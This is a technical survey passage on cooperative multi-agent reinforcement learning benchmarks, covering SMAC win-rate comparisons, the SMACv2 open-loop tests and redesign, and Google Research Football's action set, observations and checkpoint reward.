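- A smaller store of past games, 5,000 instead of 20,000, made learning steadier. Old games go out of date quickly because the teammates in them no longer play the same way.

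The next table collects the Super Hard results. The MAPPO columns use the version with duplicate information removed from the critic's input. The shorter training runs use the same number of steps as RODE, a competing method. The last column comes from Hu and colleagues, who applied the same improvements to QMIX and its rivals to compare them fairly.

| Map | QMIX, 2019 | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, shorter training | QMIX tuned per map, Hu and colleagues | QMIX in the fair comparison |
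|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 69% | – | 87% | 91% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49% | – | 70% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3% | 60% | 84% | 88% | 78% | 93% | 84% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 90% | 83% | 84% | 75% | 93% | 75% |
| corridor | 1% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

VDN also did much better in the fair comparison. In 2019 it had won 1% on MMM2 and nothing on corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 27m_vs_30m. With the improved settings it won at least 87% on all four. QMIX kept a clear lead only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, with 75% to VDN's 43%. Much of the gap between the two methods in 2019 therefore came from the training settings. Several newer methods had been reported to beat QMIX by loosening its rule about how the agents' values combine, but QMIX had the best average in this comparison.

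The order of difficulty had also changed. Corridor had the lowest QMIX score in 2019 and was now at 100%. The tuned QMIX's lowest score was 90%, on 5m_vs_6m, a map labelled only Hard.

These win rates don't show whether the agents were reacting to the battle or had learned a fixed sequence of moves. *SMACv2* (2022) tested this with agents whose only inputs were the time step and their own identity.

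### Why some recent scores are still low

Several years later, *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) said that leading methods still hadn't solved corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The paper's own method won 40% of games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z after 5 million training steps, about 30 percentage points more than QMIX. With the same number of steps, Li and colleagues got 15% from QMIX and 66% from RIIT, the best of the nine methods they compared.

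The claim is wrong for the original corridor map. By 2021, IPPO, MAPPO, the tuned QMIX and the QMIX that Yu and colleagues trained for comparison had all won at least 80% of games there. Jin and colleagues did not test corridor themselves, and they did not include MAPPO in their comparisons.

Training length partly explains the low scores on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. With the shorter training in the table above, MAPPO's win rate falls from 91% to 52% on MMM2, and from 97% to 72% even on 3s5z, an Easy map. Li and colleagues trained for 5 million steps on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and only 1 to 2 million on their other seven maps.

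A team can also be close to winning when its win rate is still zero. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), agents with a 0% win rate killed nearly all the enemies and then lost to the last one. After more training on the same task, they won about 80% of the time.

Different settings explain another part of the gap. Jin and colleagues kept QMIX's original configuration to compare their method with it directly. The network had 64 units in its memory layer, and random exploration fell to its minimum after 50,000 steps. Hu and colleagues had raised both numbers, and each change gained them about 20 points on this map. An untuned QMIX is a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of one new idea, but its score is weak evidence of whether the map can be won.

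Tuning can also use far more computing than the final training run. Pantè and colleagues calculated that the search grid in the MAPPO study contained 1,728 combinations of settings. At 10 million steps each, a full search would take about 17 billion steps for one map. Yu and colleagues described their tuning as minimal and gave QMIX a search of equal size, so their comparison was fair. But someone who trains MAPPO once with default settings shouldn't expect the same scores.

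Pantè and colleagues showed how much MAPPO's results can depend on its settings. With the defaults of a popular code library, MAPPO won 16% of its battles on 3s5z and 4% on 3s_vs_4z after 10 million steps. With the settings that Yu and colleagues had found, it won roughly three quarters on the first map and more than 84% on the second. The opponent's level was different from the usual one, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the tables above.

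Reported win rates also depend on how researchers summarise their runs. If five runs end with win rates of 90%, 88%, 85%, 84% and 5%, the median is 85% but the mean is about 70%. Yu and colleagues reported medians. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO's median was 84% and the standard deviation between runs was 34 points, so some runs must have ended far lower. Jin and colleagues reported means, which make such failures more visible.

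Finally, Jin and colleagues may not have tested quite the same task. They use the old map names but say that all their maps are SMACv2 variants, with random starting positions and, on some maps, random armies. They found that their agents were often ahead on MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z when time ran out. When they raised the limit from 180 to 250 steps on MMM2 and from 170 to 300 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the win rates rose clearly on both maps, which suggests that slow play caused some of the losses. But SMAC's rules forbid changing the time limit, so the higher scores don't count as results on the benchmark.

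Researchers have solved these maps in the sense that known methods can win most battles on them, but a standard method with its original settings and a few million training steps may still lose most of them.

### The strength of the built-in opponent

A map's difficulty label is separate from the strength of its opponent. StarCraft II's scripted player has ten levels, and SMAC uses level 7, "very difficult", on every map. Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change this setting. According to Jin and colleagues, the scripted player cheats at the top three levels by seeing the whole map at level 8, getting extra resources at level 9, and doing both at level 10. SMAC's battles have no economy, so the extra resources should make no difference.

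Papers don't always make the difficulty level clear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say only that they chose the hardest one, which could mean level 7, the hardest without cheating, or level 10. The level names are also ambiguous, since "very hard" is level 6 in one paper and level 7 in another.

In July 2026, Pantè and colleagues reported that agents learned much more slowly against level 5 than against level 7 on three maps, although one would expect the lower level to be easier. They trained MAPPO from scratch against both levels on 10m_vs_11m, 3s_vs_4z and 3s5z, with five runs each.

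Their explanation is that the game's developers designed the levels for human players, so some level 5 tactics may be easy for a person to beat but hard for learning agents. They did not examine the opponent's behavior to check this. They also tested only one algorithm, with default settings, on three maps, so the result doesn't establish that level 5 is harder in general. It does show that researchers can't treat the level number as a measure of difficulty without testing it.

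This matters for curriculum learning, in which agents start with easier tasks and move to harder ones. Jin and colleagues built a curriculum from the opponent levels. Training starts at level 5. The program raises the level by one when the team's recent results are good, steady and improving, and lowers it when they keep getting worse. Tests still use level 7.

The curriculum teams often started slowly. On some Hard maps, they could need more than 500,000 steps to begin improving, while ordinary methods needed about 200,000. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test levels. The delay could also be explained by level 5 being harder for their agents, but Jin and colleagues did not compare the levels directly.

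Changing the level could also disrupt learning. Jin and colleagues combined their curriculum with a new way of working out each agent's contribution. Without this addition, the win rate on 8m_vs_9m, eight marines against nine, ended at about 68% instead of 80%, and on 2c_vs_64zg the team improved at first but got steadily worse after about 600,000 steps. Varying the opponent's level may therefore account for only part of the gains they report.

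## SMACv2: the test that exposed fixed action sequences, and the redesign

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested whether SMAC's winning teams react to the battle or replay a fixed list of moves. They trained agents that received almost no information about the battle, and these agents still won on many maps. They then designed a new set of battles, also called SMACv2, in which a fixed list of moves fails.

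### Why a predictable battle needs no observations

Suppose that every battle starts in the same state and that the game is deterministic, which means that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose also that the agents follow the best possible policies and make no random choices. (Such a game always has a best joint policy without random choices.) Then:

1. The agents' first observations are the same in every battle, so their first actions are too.
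2. The same actions lead to the same second state, where the agents again observe the same things and act in the same way.
3. This continues to the end, so every battle is identical. What agent i does at step t is a fixed action aᵢ(t).
4. If the agents ignore their observations and play back the list aᵢ(t), nothing about the battle changes, and they earn the same reward.

Researchers call a policy open-loop if it uses only the time step and the agent's identity, and closed-loop if it also uses observations. A deterministic game with a fixed start always has an open-loop policy that is as good as any closed-loop one. Partial observability can't matter in such a game, because agents can do just as well without observations. In the earlier example of two agents and an enemy to the north or south, agent 2 had a problem only because the enemy's side was random. If the enemy always stood to the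 north, agent 2 could learn to walk north without seeing it.

SMAC's battles always start the same way, but the argument holds exactly only if the game adds no randomness afterwards. If the game adds a little randomness, an open-loop policy may still win most of the time.

### Agents that see only the time step

Ellis and colleagues trained a closed-loop and an open-loop version of both MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents received SMAC's usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their identity number. Both versions could use the full state during training. The researchers ran each version three times per map, for 10 million steps, but trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved.

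Open-loop MAPPO did as well as closed-loop MAPPO on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. Closed-loop MAPPO did much better on 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m, but Ellis and colleagues still describe the open-loop win rates on those maps as high. That description is generous for 27m_vs_30m, where neither version reached a 60% win rate during training. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on corridor and 2c_vs_64zg.

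Open-loop QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg and on MMM2, a Super Hard map. Neither algorithm learned a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

An open-loop win shows that a map doesn't require observations, but a loss is weaker evidence that it does, because the algorithm may have missed a winning sequence of moves. This happened on 2c_vs_64zg, where MAPPO's failure alone would have suggested that agents need to see the zerglings. The four remaining maps may need observations, or they may just be hard to explore.

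The open-loop agents kept the mask that marks their legal actions, which carries some information about the battle because an agent can attack only living enemies within range. Suppose that at step 20 an agent's first choice is to attack enemy 4, its second is to attack enemy 2, and its third is to walk east. If enemy 4 is already dead, the mask rules out that attack and the agent shoots enemy 2, so it adapts to the battle without an observation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can win with very little information, but not that they could win by replaying a completely fixed list of actions.

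### Predicting QMIX's values with the features hidden

The second test used QMIX's estimates of how well a battle was going. For each map, Ellis and colleagues trained three QMIX policies with the settings of Hu and colleagues. Each policy produced 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation. The researchers used these recordings to train a new network to predict the original network's joint value, Q_tot. In one condition, the new network received all the features. In another, they set every ally and enemy feature to zero in both the agents' observations and the global state, which left the network little information except how far the battle had progressed.

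They divided the root-mean-square error by the mean value to get a relative error. On 5m_vs_6m, for example, the mean value was 8.1 and the root-mean-square error with everything hidden was 1.71, or 21% of the mean. The table compares these relative errors with the open-loop test results.

| Map | Error, everything visible | Error, everything hidden | Good open-loop policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 2.5% | 3.7% | no curve published |
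| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6% | 5.1% | yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6% | 6.1% | yes |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8% | 7.2% | yes, with QMIX |
| corridor | 3.7% | 7.8% | no |
| MMM2 | 3.8% | 8% | yes, with QMIX |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1% | 8.7% | no |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2% | 12% | no |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14% | 21% | no |

When everything was hidden, the error stayed below 10% on seven of the nine maps. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the observations add little to what QMIX can infer from the time step. The two tests roughly agree, since open-loop policies failed on all three of the maps with the largest errors.

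However, predicting how a battle will go is easier than choosing the right action. On corridor, the network predicted the value to within 7.8% (about 0.55 on a mean of 7.0), but neither algorithm learned to win there without observations. The difference in value between attacking the right zergling and the wrong one may be smaller than that error. The recordings also come from trained teams, whose battles probably follow similar courses, so the recordings provide little evidence about what an agent should do when a battle goes differently.

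The researchers also hid one kind of feature at a time. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding only the enemies' health raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, which is most of the increase from hiding everything. So the observations were of some use to QMIX on that map, even though an open-loop policy could do well there.

### Why memory can help agents that don't need to see

The smallest error in the table is for 3s_vs_5z, the kiting map. This seems to conflict with the 2019 comparison of QMIX with and without memory, in which Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents didn't need memory on 3s5z but that it was crucial for learning to kite on 3s_vs_5z. Needing memory there might suggest that the agents keep track of things they can no longer see.

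The two results are compatible because the experiments withheld different information. The memoryless agents of 2019 could see the battle but had no record of earlier steps, while Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents knew the current timestep but couldn't see the battle. An agent with memory can count steps, and a kiting stalker could use the count to tell when its weapon has recharged, without needing its teammates' observations.

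The 2019 comparison therefore shows that the current observation wasn't enough for those agents to learn the map, but not what they had to remember. Researchers could test this by giving a memoryless agent the time step or the recharge time and seeing whether it learns to kite. The open-loop test doesn't settle the question either. Ellis and colleagues don't list 3s_vs_5z among the four maps where the open-loop policy failed, which implies that it learned something there, but they published no open-loop learning curve for that map.

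### Meaningful partial observability

Some randomness is necessary for partial observability to matter, but it isn't sufficient. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful if one agent observes information that is:

- relevant to another agent's current or future choice of action,
- unknown to that other agent, and
- impossible for the other agent to infer from its own observation.

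The north-south example meets all three conditions. Agent 1 sees where the enemy is, agent 2 needs that information, and agent 2 can't infer it from its first observation. If neither agent could find out the enemy's location, it would be hidden but useless to the team, and agent 2 wouldn't need its teammate if it could work out the location alone.

SMAC mostly does not meet these conditions because its agents see farther than they can shoot and the armies start close together. A team can walk forward and attack whatever comes into view, and neighbouring agents usually see the same enemies. An agent may not know whether a distant teammate is still alive when another agent does, but this matters only if knowing would change what the first agent should do.

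### What SMACv2 changes

SMACv2 keeps the same kind of battle and randomises its start. Each scenario uses units from one of StarCraft's three factions, because the game doesn't allow mixed teams. The program draws each unit's type separately:

| Faction | 45% chance | 45% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | stalker | zealot | colossus |
| Terran | marine | marauder | medivac |
| Zerg | zergling | hydralisk | baneling |

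The last unit in each row is deliberately rare. Colossi are so powerful that a battle with many of them would depend mostly on who used them better, and medivacs can't attack. Ellis and colleagues found that in battles with many banelings, agents learned to spread out and hide in the corners so that the enemy's banelings might blow themselves up.

For a team of five, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign types to agents. About 41% of five-unit teams and 88% of twenty-unit teams contain at least one rare unit. Agent 1 may be a zealot in one battle and a colossus in the next, so it can no longer use its identity number to determine how to fight.

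SMACv2 uses two kinds of starting positions, so an agent can no longer assume that the enemy will arrive from the east. In a reflect start, the program places the allies at random on one side of the map and the enemies in mirror-image positions on the other. In a surround start, the allies begin in the centre with enemies along all four diagonals.

SMACv2 also replaces the fixed sight and shooting ranges with each unit's real values from StarCraft II. In SMAC, a zealot could choose to attack an enemy at distance 6, and the game would move it into range automatically. In SMACv2, short-range units must get closer before they can choose to attack, although every unit has an attack range of at least 2 because the true values made attacking too difficult. Each agent now also observes its own map coordinates.

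The benchmark has 15 scenarios, five for each faction. Three of each five are symmetric, with 5, 10 or 20 units on each side and the same unit types in both armies. The other two are asymmetric, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23, and the program draws the enemy's extra units from the same probabilities. These probabilities don't change between training and testing, so the agents have to cope with new combinations of familiar units, but not with unfamiliar units or starting patterns.

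### How the 2022 algorithms did

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, an open-loop version of MAPPO, IPPO, and QPLEX, a value-based method that combines the agents' values more flexibly than QMIX does. They trained each method three times per scenario, for 10 million steps each time.

The open-loop agents failed on all 15 scenarios, including those where QMIX and MAPPO often won. The open-loop agents still had the same legal-action mask, so the mask alone isn't enough to win these battles.

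QMIX generally did best. It was far ahead of MAPPO on protoss_20_vs_20 and protoss_10_vs_11. On the other maps the two finished close, though QMIX learned faster. MAPPO was still improving at the end on several of the larger maps, so a longer run might have changed the order. It also lacked the improved critic inputs that Yu and colleagues had used on SMAC, because adding them would have required changing the environment's code. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that the global state did little to help MAPPO's critic. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, especially those with 20 units on each side.

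All the algorithms did worse on the Zerg scenarios than on the others. Adding agents to both sides made little difference, but win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, particularly in the battles of 20 against 23.

In the value-prediction test, hiding all the features also raised the error more on the new maps than on the old ones. The error rose from 6% to 18% on the five-unit Protoss map, from 9% to 24% on the Terran map and from 16% to 33% on the Zerg map. The largest increase on the old maps was about 7 percentage points, on 5m_vs_6m.

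Ellis and colleagues then tested MAPPO on the five-unit maps, removing the changes one at a time. Without random starting positions, its win rate rose to nearly 100%. Using only one unit type also made the battles easier for every faction, though only slightly for Terran teams of marines. The new sight and attack ranges added only a little difficulty. Reflect and surround starts were about equally hard, and mixing them was no harder than using either alone, probably because an agent can tell from its first observation which one it is in.

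Ellis and colleagues also trained MAPPO without memory. It won clearly fewer battles but still learned reasonable policies. They concluded that SMACv2 is hard mainly because agents must handle many different battles, and only secondarily because they can't see everything. The redesign made observations necessary, but it did much less to make one agent depend on what another had seen.

### Shortcuts that random starts leave open

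Agents that train together can also make one another predictable. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which four agents earn rewards for predicting each other's actions. Agents that could see and remember scored 9.97, but agents that could do neither still scored 9.23 because the team had settled on simple habits that needed no observation. With scripted players in place of two of the four agents, every kind of team scored below 5.

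They then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The random starting point had the same effect as SMACv2's random armies, because agents had to observe something before they could know what to do.

SMACv2's open-loop results show that habits alone don't win its battles. They don't show how much the agents need memory or information from teammates, and Ellis and colleagues gave no way to measure whether partial observability is meaningful. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, proposed several measures. The simplest is the gap

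Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory),

where J is the average reward in testing. They compared pairs of training runs that were identical except for the memory, and counted a map as needing memory only if the gap was reliably above zero.

They tested IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including SMAC and SMACv2 maps in SMAX, a simplified re-creation of the battles that runs without StarCraft II. Only 43% of the 37 scenarios needed memory for high rewards. This figure covers all the benchmarks together, so it isn't an estimate for SMACv2. A need for memory also doesn't show that partial observability is meaningful, because an agent might only be remembering its own past, as in kiting.

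### The extended partial observability challenge

Ellis and colleagues built a harder variant of SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge (EPO), to make agents depend on each other's information. In EPO, the first agent to see an enemy can observe it normally from then on. The program makes one random draw for every other agent, which with probability p lets that agent see the enemy whenever it is within sight range. Otherwise, the agent can't see that enemy while the first agent is alive, even at close range. If the first agent dies, the next agent to come within sight range of the enemy takes over the first agent's role, and the program draws again for the others.

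At the recommended setting, p = 0, only one agent at a time can see each enemy. Suppose agent 1 sees a badly wounded marauder that its teammates should help kill. They can't see the marauder, and EPO has no message channel, so they have to learn about it from agent 1's behavior, such as where agent 1 moves.

EPO also removes the legal-action mask. An agent can try to attack an out-of-range enemy, but it then does nothing for that step. With the mask in place, Ellis and colleagues had found little difference between p = 0 and p = 1. They think this is because agents could always favour attack actions and rely on the mask to block the impossible ones. This also supports the concern about the original open-loop test, where the agents had the same mask.

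EPO has one map per faction, each with six allies against five enemies. SMACv2 includes the extra ally because in even battles the agents were too busy with basic fighting for the choice of target to matter much.

When p was 1 and every agent could see normally, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these maps. At p = 0, they struggled to reach modest win rates. The armies and starting rules are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from the hidden information. QMIX's win rate generally dropped less than MAPPO's.

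Results at p = 0.5 were almost as bad as at p = 0. On average, three or four of the six agents can see each enemy, but the chance that all six can see it is only 0.5⁵, or about 3%. When a team tries to concentrate its fire, some members will nearly always be unable to see the target.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still win far fewer battles on SMACv2 than on the original maps. *GRASP* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained four algorithms for 10 million steps, with three runs each. Its own method calculates a shared direction from all the agents' gradients and adds it to each agent's update. *MAGIC* (2026) compared six algorithms on the five-unit Protoss map, with five runs each. The table gives the best win rate in each comparison alongside the older methods' scores.

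| Scenario | Study | Best method | Best win rate | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 agents | *MAGIC* | MAGIC | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36.8% |
| Protoss, 10 agents | Zhou and colleagues | GRASP | 56.3% | 49.1% | – |
| Terran, 10 agents | Zhou and colleagues | MA²E | 58.3% | 57.1% | – |
| Zerg, 5 agents | Zhou and colleagues | GRASP | 49.1% | 41.8% | – |

On five original SMAC maps, MAGIC won between 83% and 98% of its battles. GRASP won 97% on MMM2 and 91% on 5m_vs_6m.

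The improvements over MAPPO are less certain than the low scores. GRASP won 46.7% on the Terran map to MAPPO's 57.1%, although Zhou and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms MAPPO. On the two maps where GRASP did better, it led by about 7 percentage points, with standard deviations between runs of 4 to 10 points. MAGIC's lead of 19 points is more convincing. But MAPPO won only 55% on corridor in the same study, while Yu and colleagues had reached 100% with it, so a better-tuned MAPPO might have narrowed the gap on SMACv2 too.

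Some comparisons also use much less training. In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained for 2 million steps on the maps with ten units per side. Their method, which divides the agents among subtasks, did better than QMIX and QPLEX, but those methods had a fifth of the training that Ellis and colleagues gave them. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports that its method had an advantage on the original maps but not on SMACv2. Its SMACv2 runs were far shorter than those of the QMIX and MAPPO teams used for comparison, so shorter training may partly explain the result.

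The asymmetric scenarios remain especially hard. In *O-MAPL* (2025), agents trained only on recorded battles and judgements about which ones were better. The best win rate was 23% on protoss_20_vs_23 and 18% on terran_10_vs_11, compared with 94% on the original SMAC's corridor map. These scores depend partly on the quality of the recordings, which is limited on SMACv2. *MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX to produce such recordings and couldn't get a win rate close to 100%.

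The best possible win rate on SMACv2 is unclear and may be below 100%. A random draw might sometimes give the enemy an army or a position that no policy could beat, particularly when the enemy has extra units. On most of the old maps, researchers eventually won nearly every battle, which proved that those battles were winnable.

SMACv2 also keeps SMAC's shaped reward, so a losing team can still earn a lot of reward. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but had a similar win rate. The paper argues that reward is the better measure in such cases because agents train to maximise it. That is a fair way to compare learning algorithms, but the benchmark's stated goal is to win battles, so the extra reward doesn't make the new method better than QMIX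 at SMACv2.

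## Google Research Football: the simulator, its rewards and its opponent

A GRF match lasts 3,000 steps and can end without a goal, whereas a SMAC battle lasts a few hundred steps at most, and by default agents receive a reward for every hit. Kurach and colleagues built GRF on Gameplay Football, an open-source game by Bastiaan Konings Schuiling. Two teams of eleven play under the usual rules, with offside, corners, free kicks, penalties, and yellow and red cards. Players get tired faster when they sprint.

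The game accepts an action for each controlled player every tenth of a second, so the 3,000 steps amount to five minutes of play, which represent a 90-minute match. EnvPool is a library that runs many copies of the game at once, and its documentation page, *Google Research Football*, lists a default of ten physics updates per action.

### Randomness

By default, chance affects both the engine and the built-in opponent's choices. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that chance can change the result of a pass or a shot. The same pass from the same position may reach a teammate in one match and a defender in another, so the agents have to see where the ball went before they can choose what to do next.

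GRF also has a deterministic mode. A full match always starts from the same line-up, so in this mode, as in a deterministic SMAC battle, some fixed list of actions would do as well as any policy that uses observations of the game.

Song and colleagues count the default randomness as an advantage over SMAC. It probably is one, but they didn't test how well a fixed list of moves would do in football. Ellis and colleagues ran that kind of test on SMAC by training agents without observations.

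The randomness is also repeatable. EnvPool's tests check that the same random-number seed and actions always produce the same match, and that a different seed changes it. Restarting every match from one seed would make the game predictable again.

### Nineteen actions

Each controlled player has the same 19 actions throughout the match:

| Kind | Actions | Number | Continues until stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
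| Moving | eight directions | 8 | yes |
| Kicking | short pass, long pass, high pass, shot | 4 | no |
| Running style | sprint, dribble | 2 | yes |
| Tackling | slide | 1 | no |
| Stopping | stop moving, stop sprinting, stop dribbling | 3 | – |
| Idle | no new command | 1 | – |

When an agent idles, its player keeps moving in the last direction the agent chose. If an agent chooses "right" and then idles for 20 steps, its player runs to the right for two seconds. To halt the player, the agent has to choose "stop moving".

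Kurach and colleagues also tried an action that switched control to a different player in defence. They removed it because the learned policies used it to hand players back to the scripted program that moves the rest of the team. An optional larger action set still has a similar loophole, a 20th action that lets the built-in program decide what the player does. Song and colleagues advise against using this action because the agents are supposed to learn these decisions themselves.

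### No list of legal actions

SMAC gives each agent a mask at every step showing which actions are possible. GRF doesn't, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Mingling Foresight with Imagination*. A defender 40 metres from the ball can choose "shot", and the agent has to learn from experience that the choice is useless. In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare football environments and still list GRF as having no action mask.

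Many researchers add their own. DI-engine's *Google Research Football (Gfootball)*, the guide to another training library, describes an input with ten extra numbers that mark whether actions such as passing and sliding are available. Song and colleagues wrote a set of rules that block certain actions, and they call this masking essential for fast training. The rules include the following:

- When the opponents have the ball, a player can't pass, shoot or dribble.
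- When the player's own team has the ball, it can't slide.
- When the ball is too far from the opponents' penalty area, it can't shoot.
- Inside that area, it can't play a high or long pass.

The first two rules mostly remove actions that make no sense at that moment. The last two remove actions that are legal but usually unwise, such as a shot from the halfway line. Such a mask gives the agents some knowledge of football before training starts, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of agents that had to learn it.

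### Three input formats

The game provides detailed raw data about the match, and Kurach and colleagues offer three ready-made ways to present the situation to an agent.

**Pixels** are the picture on the screen, 1280 × 720 in full colour. The camera doesn't show the entire pitch, and according to *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (2022), each frame shows only some of the players. A network could in principle read the other players' positions from a small map on the screen, but the standard code shrinks the picture to 96 × 72 pixels for training, which leaves very little of that map.

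**The mini-map** replaces the picture with four grids of 72 × 96 cells. One marks the agent's team, one the opponents, one the ball, and one the player the agent controls. Each column covers a little over a metre of the pitch. A single mini-map shows positions but not movement, so researchers can give the agent several consecutive ones.

**The vector** is a list of 115 numbers:

- 44 for the positions of the 22 players, two coordinates each
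- 44 for the directions in which they are moving
- 3 for the ball's position, including its height
- 3 for the ball's movement
- 3 that indicate whether the left team, the right team or nobody has the ball
- 11 that mark which player the agent controls
- 7 for the phase of the match, such as open play, a corner or a penalty

The format is still in use. *SLICR* (2026) describes football experiments with the same 115 numbers and 19 actions.

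The vector leaves out some of the raw data, including the score, the time left, the players' tiredness and their yellow cards. It also leaves out commands that are still in effect, so an agent that chose "sprint" 50 steps ago must remember this or infer it from its player's speed.

The missing score matters little if the reward is +1 for every goal, because a goal is then worth as much at 5–0 as at 0–0 and the agent has little reason to play differently when it is ahead. It would matter more to a team trained only to win, which should protect a narrow lead near the end.

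Researchers also design their own inputs. Song and colleagues added the relative position of the ball, the nearest teammate and opponent, and how tired players are. Xu and colleagues replaced absolute positions with positions relative to the player. Two papers can therefore report scores on the same football task even though their agents received different inputs.

### What the agents can see

With the vector, every agent sees all 22 players and the ball at every step. If several agents each control a player on the same team, their vectors differ only in the 11 numbers, out of 115, that mark the controlled player.

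Every agent in GRF sees the full state, so there is no meaningful partial observability: no agent sees anything its teammates can't. In *SMACv2*, Ellis and colleagues say that GRF "assumes fully observable states, which simplifies coordination".

Song and colleagues suggest limiting the players' vision in future work, which would make the game harder and more realistic. Other researchers had already tried this in *ELIGN* (2022), where an agent gets no position or speed for any player more than 0.5 units (about 27 metres) away, on a pitch 2 units long and 0.84 wide. This restriction is fairly mild, because an agent on the centre spot could still see players on roughly 43% of the pitch.

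The standard game shows players everything, but Christian Schroeder de Witt modified it to imitate human sight more closely. Each player has a field of view of 160 degrees by default, so it can't see behind itself. Nearby players block its view of those behind them, and its estimates of distance contain random errors. A midfielder may have to turn around to find out whether a teammate is free.

By contrast, in RoboCup 2D, an older simulated football league, each player is a separate program with its own noisy, local view. Qin and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning and trained MAPPO and IPPO for 30 million steps. In full matches against a scripted team, both lost by an average of nearly 13 goals. The opponent, actions and physics also differ from GRF's, so this result doesn't show how much a limited view hurts a team.

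### What stays hard with full sight

The agents still choose their actions at the same moment. Suppose a winger is about to cross the ball and a striker can run to the near post or the far post. Both can see every defender, but neither knows what the other will do. If the winger crosses to the near post and the striker runs to the far one, the attack fails.

A winger and a striker can learn a convention for choosing the same post on a cross, such as always using the one with fewer defenders. Until they have learned it, each has to adapt to a teammate whose behaviour keeps changing. The striker can correct its run a tenth of a second later, but the winger can't change the cross after kicking the ball. Ten outfield players with 19 actions each also have about 6 trillion joint actions to learn from at every step.

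Random outcomes make it harder to judge a decision. A poor pass can turn out better than a good one, so an agent may need many similar situations to find out which is better.

The largest obstacle early in training is that goals are rare. The team has to win the ball, get past the defence and beat the goalkeeper before it receives any positive reward. An agent that picks its actions at random changes direction about every quarter of a second, so it makes little progress up the pitch. It chooses to shoot on only one step in 19, usually where shooting is pointless.

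Song and colleagues saw the effect of this in five-a-side matches. When they rewarded only goals, the teams learned to keep possession without moving forward or attacking. They attribute this to the agents rarely discovering how to score and often conceding goals early in training, which taught them to play safe.

### The scoring and checkpoint rewards

GRF has two standard rewards. The **scoring** reward is +1 when the team scores and −1 when it concedes. Its total over a match equals the final goal difference.

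The **checkpoint** reward gives a team additional reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Kurach and colleagues divided the opponents' half into ten zones by distance from the goal. The team receives 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each zone. If it scores before reaching all ten, it immediately receives the reward for the remaining zones. Without that rule, a team would lose reward by shooting from a distance instead of carrying the ball through every zone.

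The table shows the total reward in a drill that ends when a team scores or loses the ball:

| What the team does | Scoring reward | Checkpoint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the ball through all ten zones and loses it | 0 | 1.0 |
| Scores after six zones | 1 | 2.0 |
| Scores from outside the zones | 1 | 2.0 |
| Loses the ball after three zones | 0 | 0.3 |

A team that scores after reaching six zones earns 0.6 for those zones, 1 for the goal and 0.4 for the four remaining zones, a total of 2.0. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same maximum for a drill in which one attacker tries to beat a goalkeeper and five defenders.

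A team that always reaches the last zone but never scores gets half the maximum reward. SMAC's shaped reward has the same weakness. An average checkpoint reward of 1.0 could come from a team that scores in half its attempts and loses the ball at once in the others, or from a team that never scores.

Each zone pays only once per episode, which prevents a team from carrying the ball back and forth to collect more. It also means that the extra reward matters less in a full match. The total for a match is

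goal difference + 1 if the team has scored at all, or
goal difference + 0.1 × zones reached if it hasn't.

A team that wins 5–0 earns a reward of 6, and only 1 of that comes from the zones. After its first goal, the zones give it no guidance for the rest of the match. A team that loses 0–1 after reaching all ten zones earns 0, the same as a team that draws 0–0 without leaving its own half.

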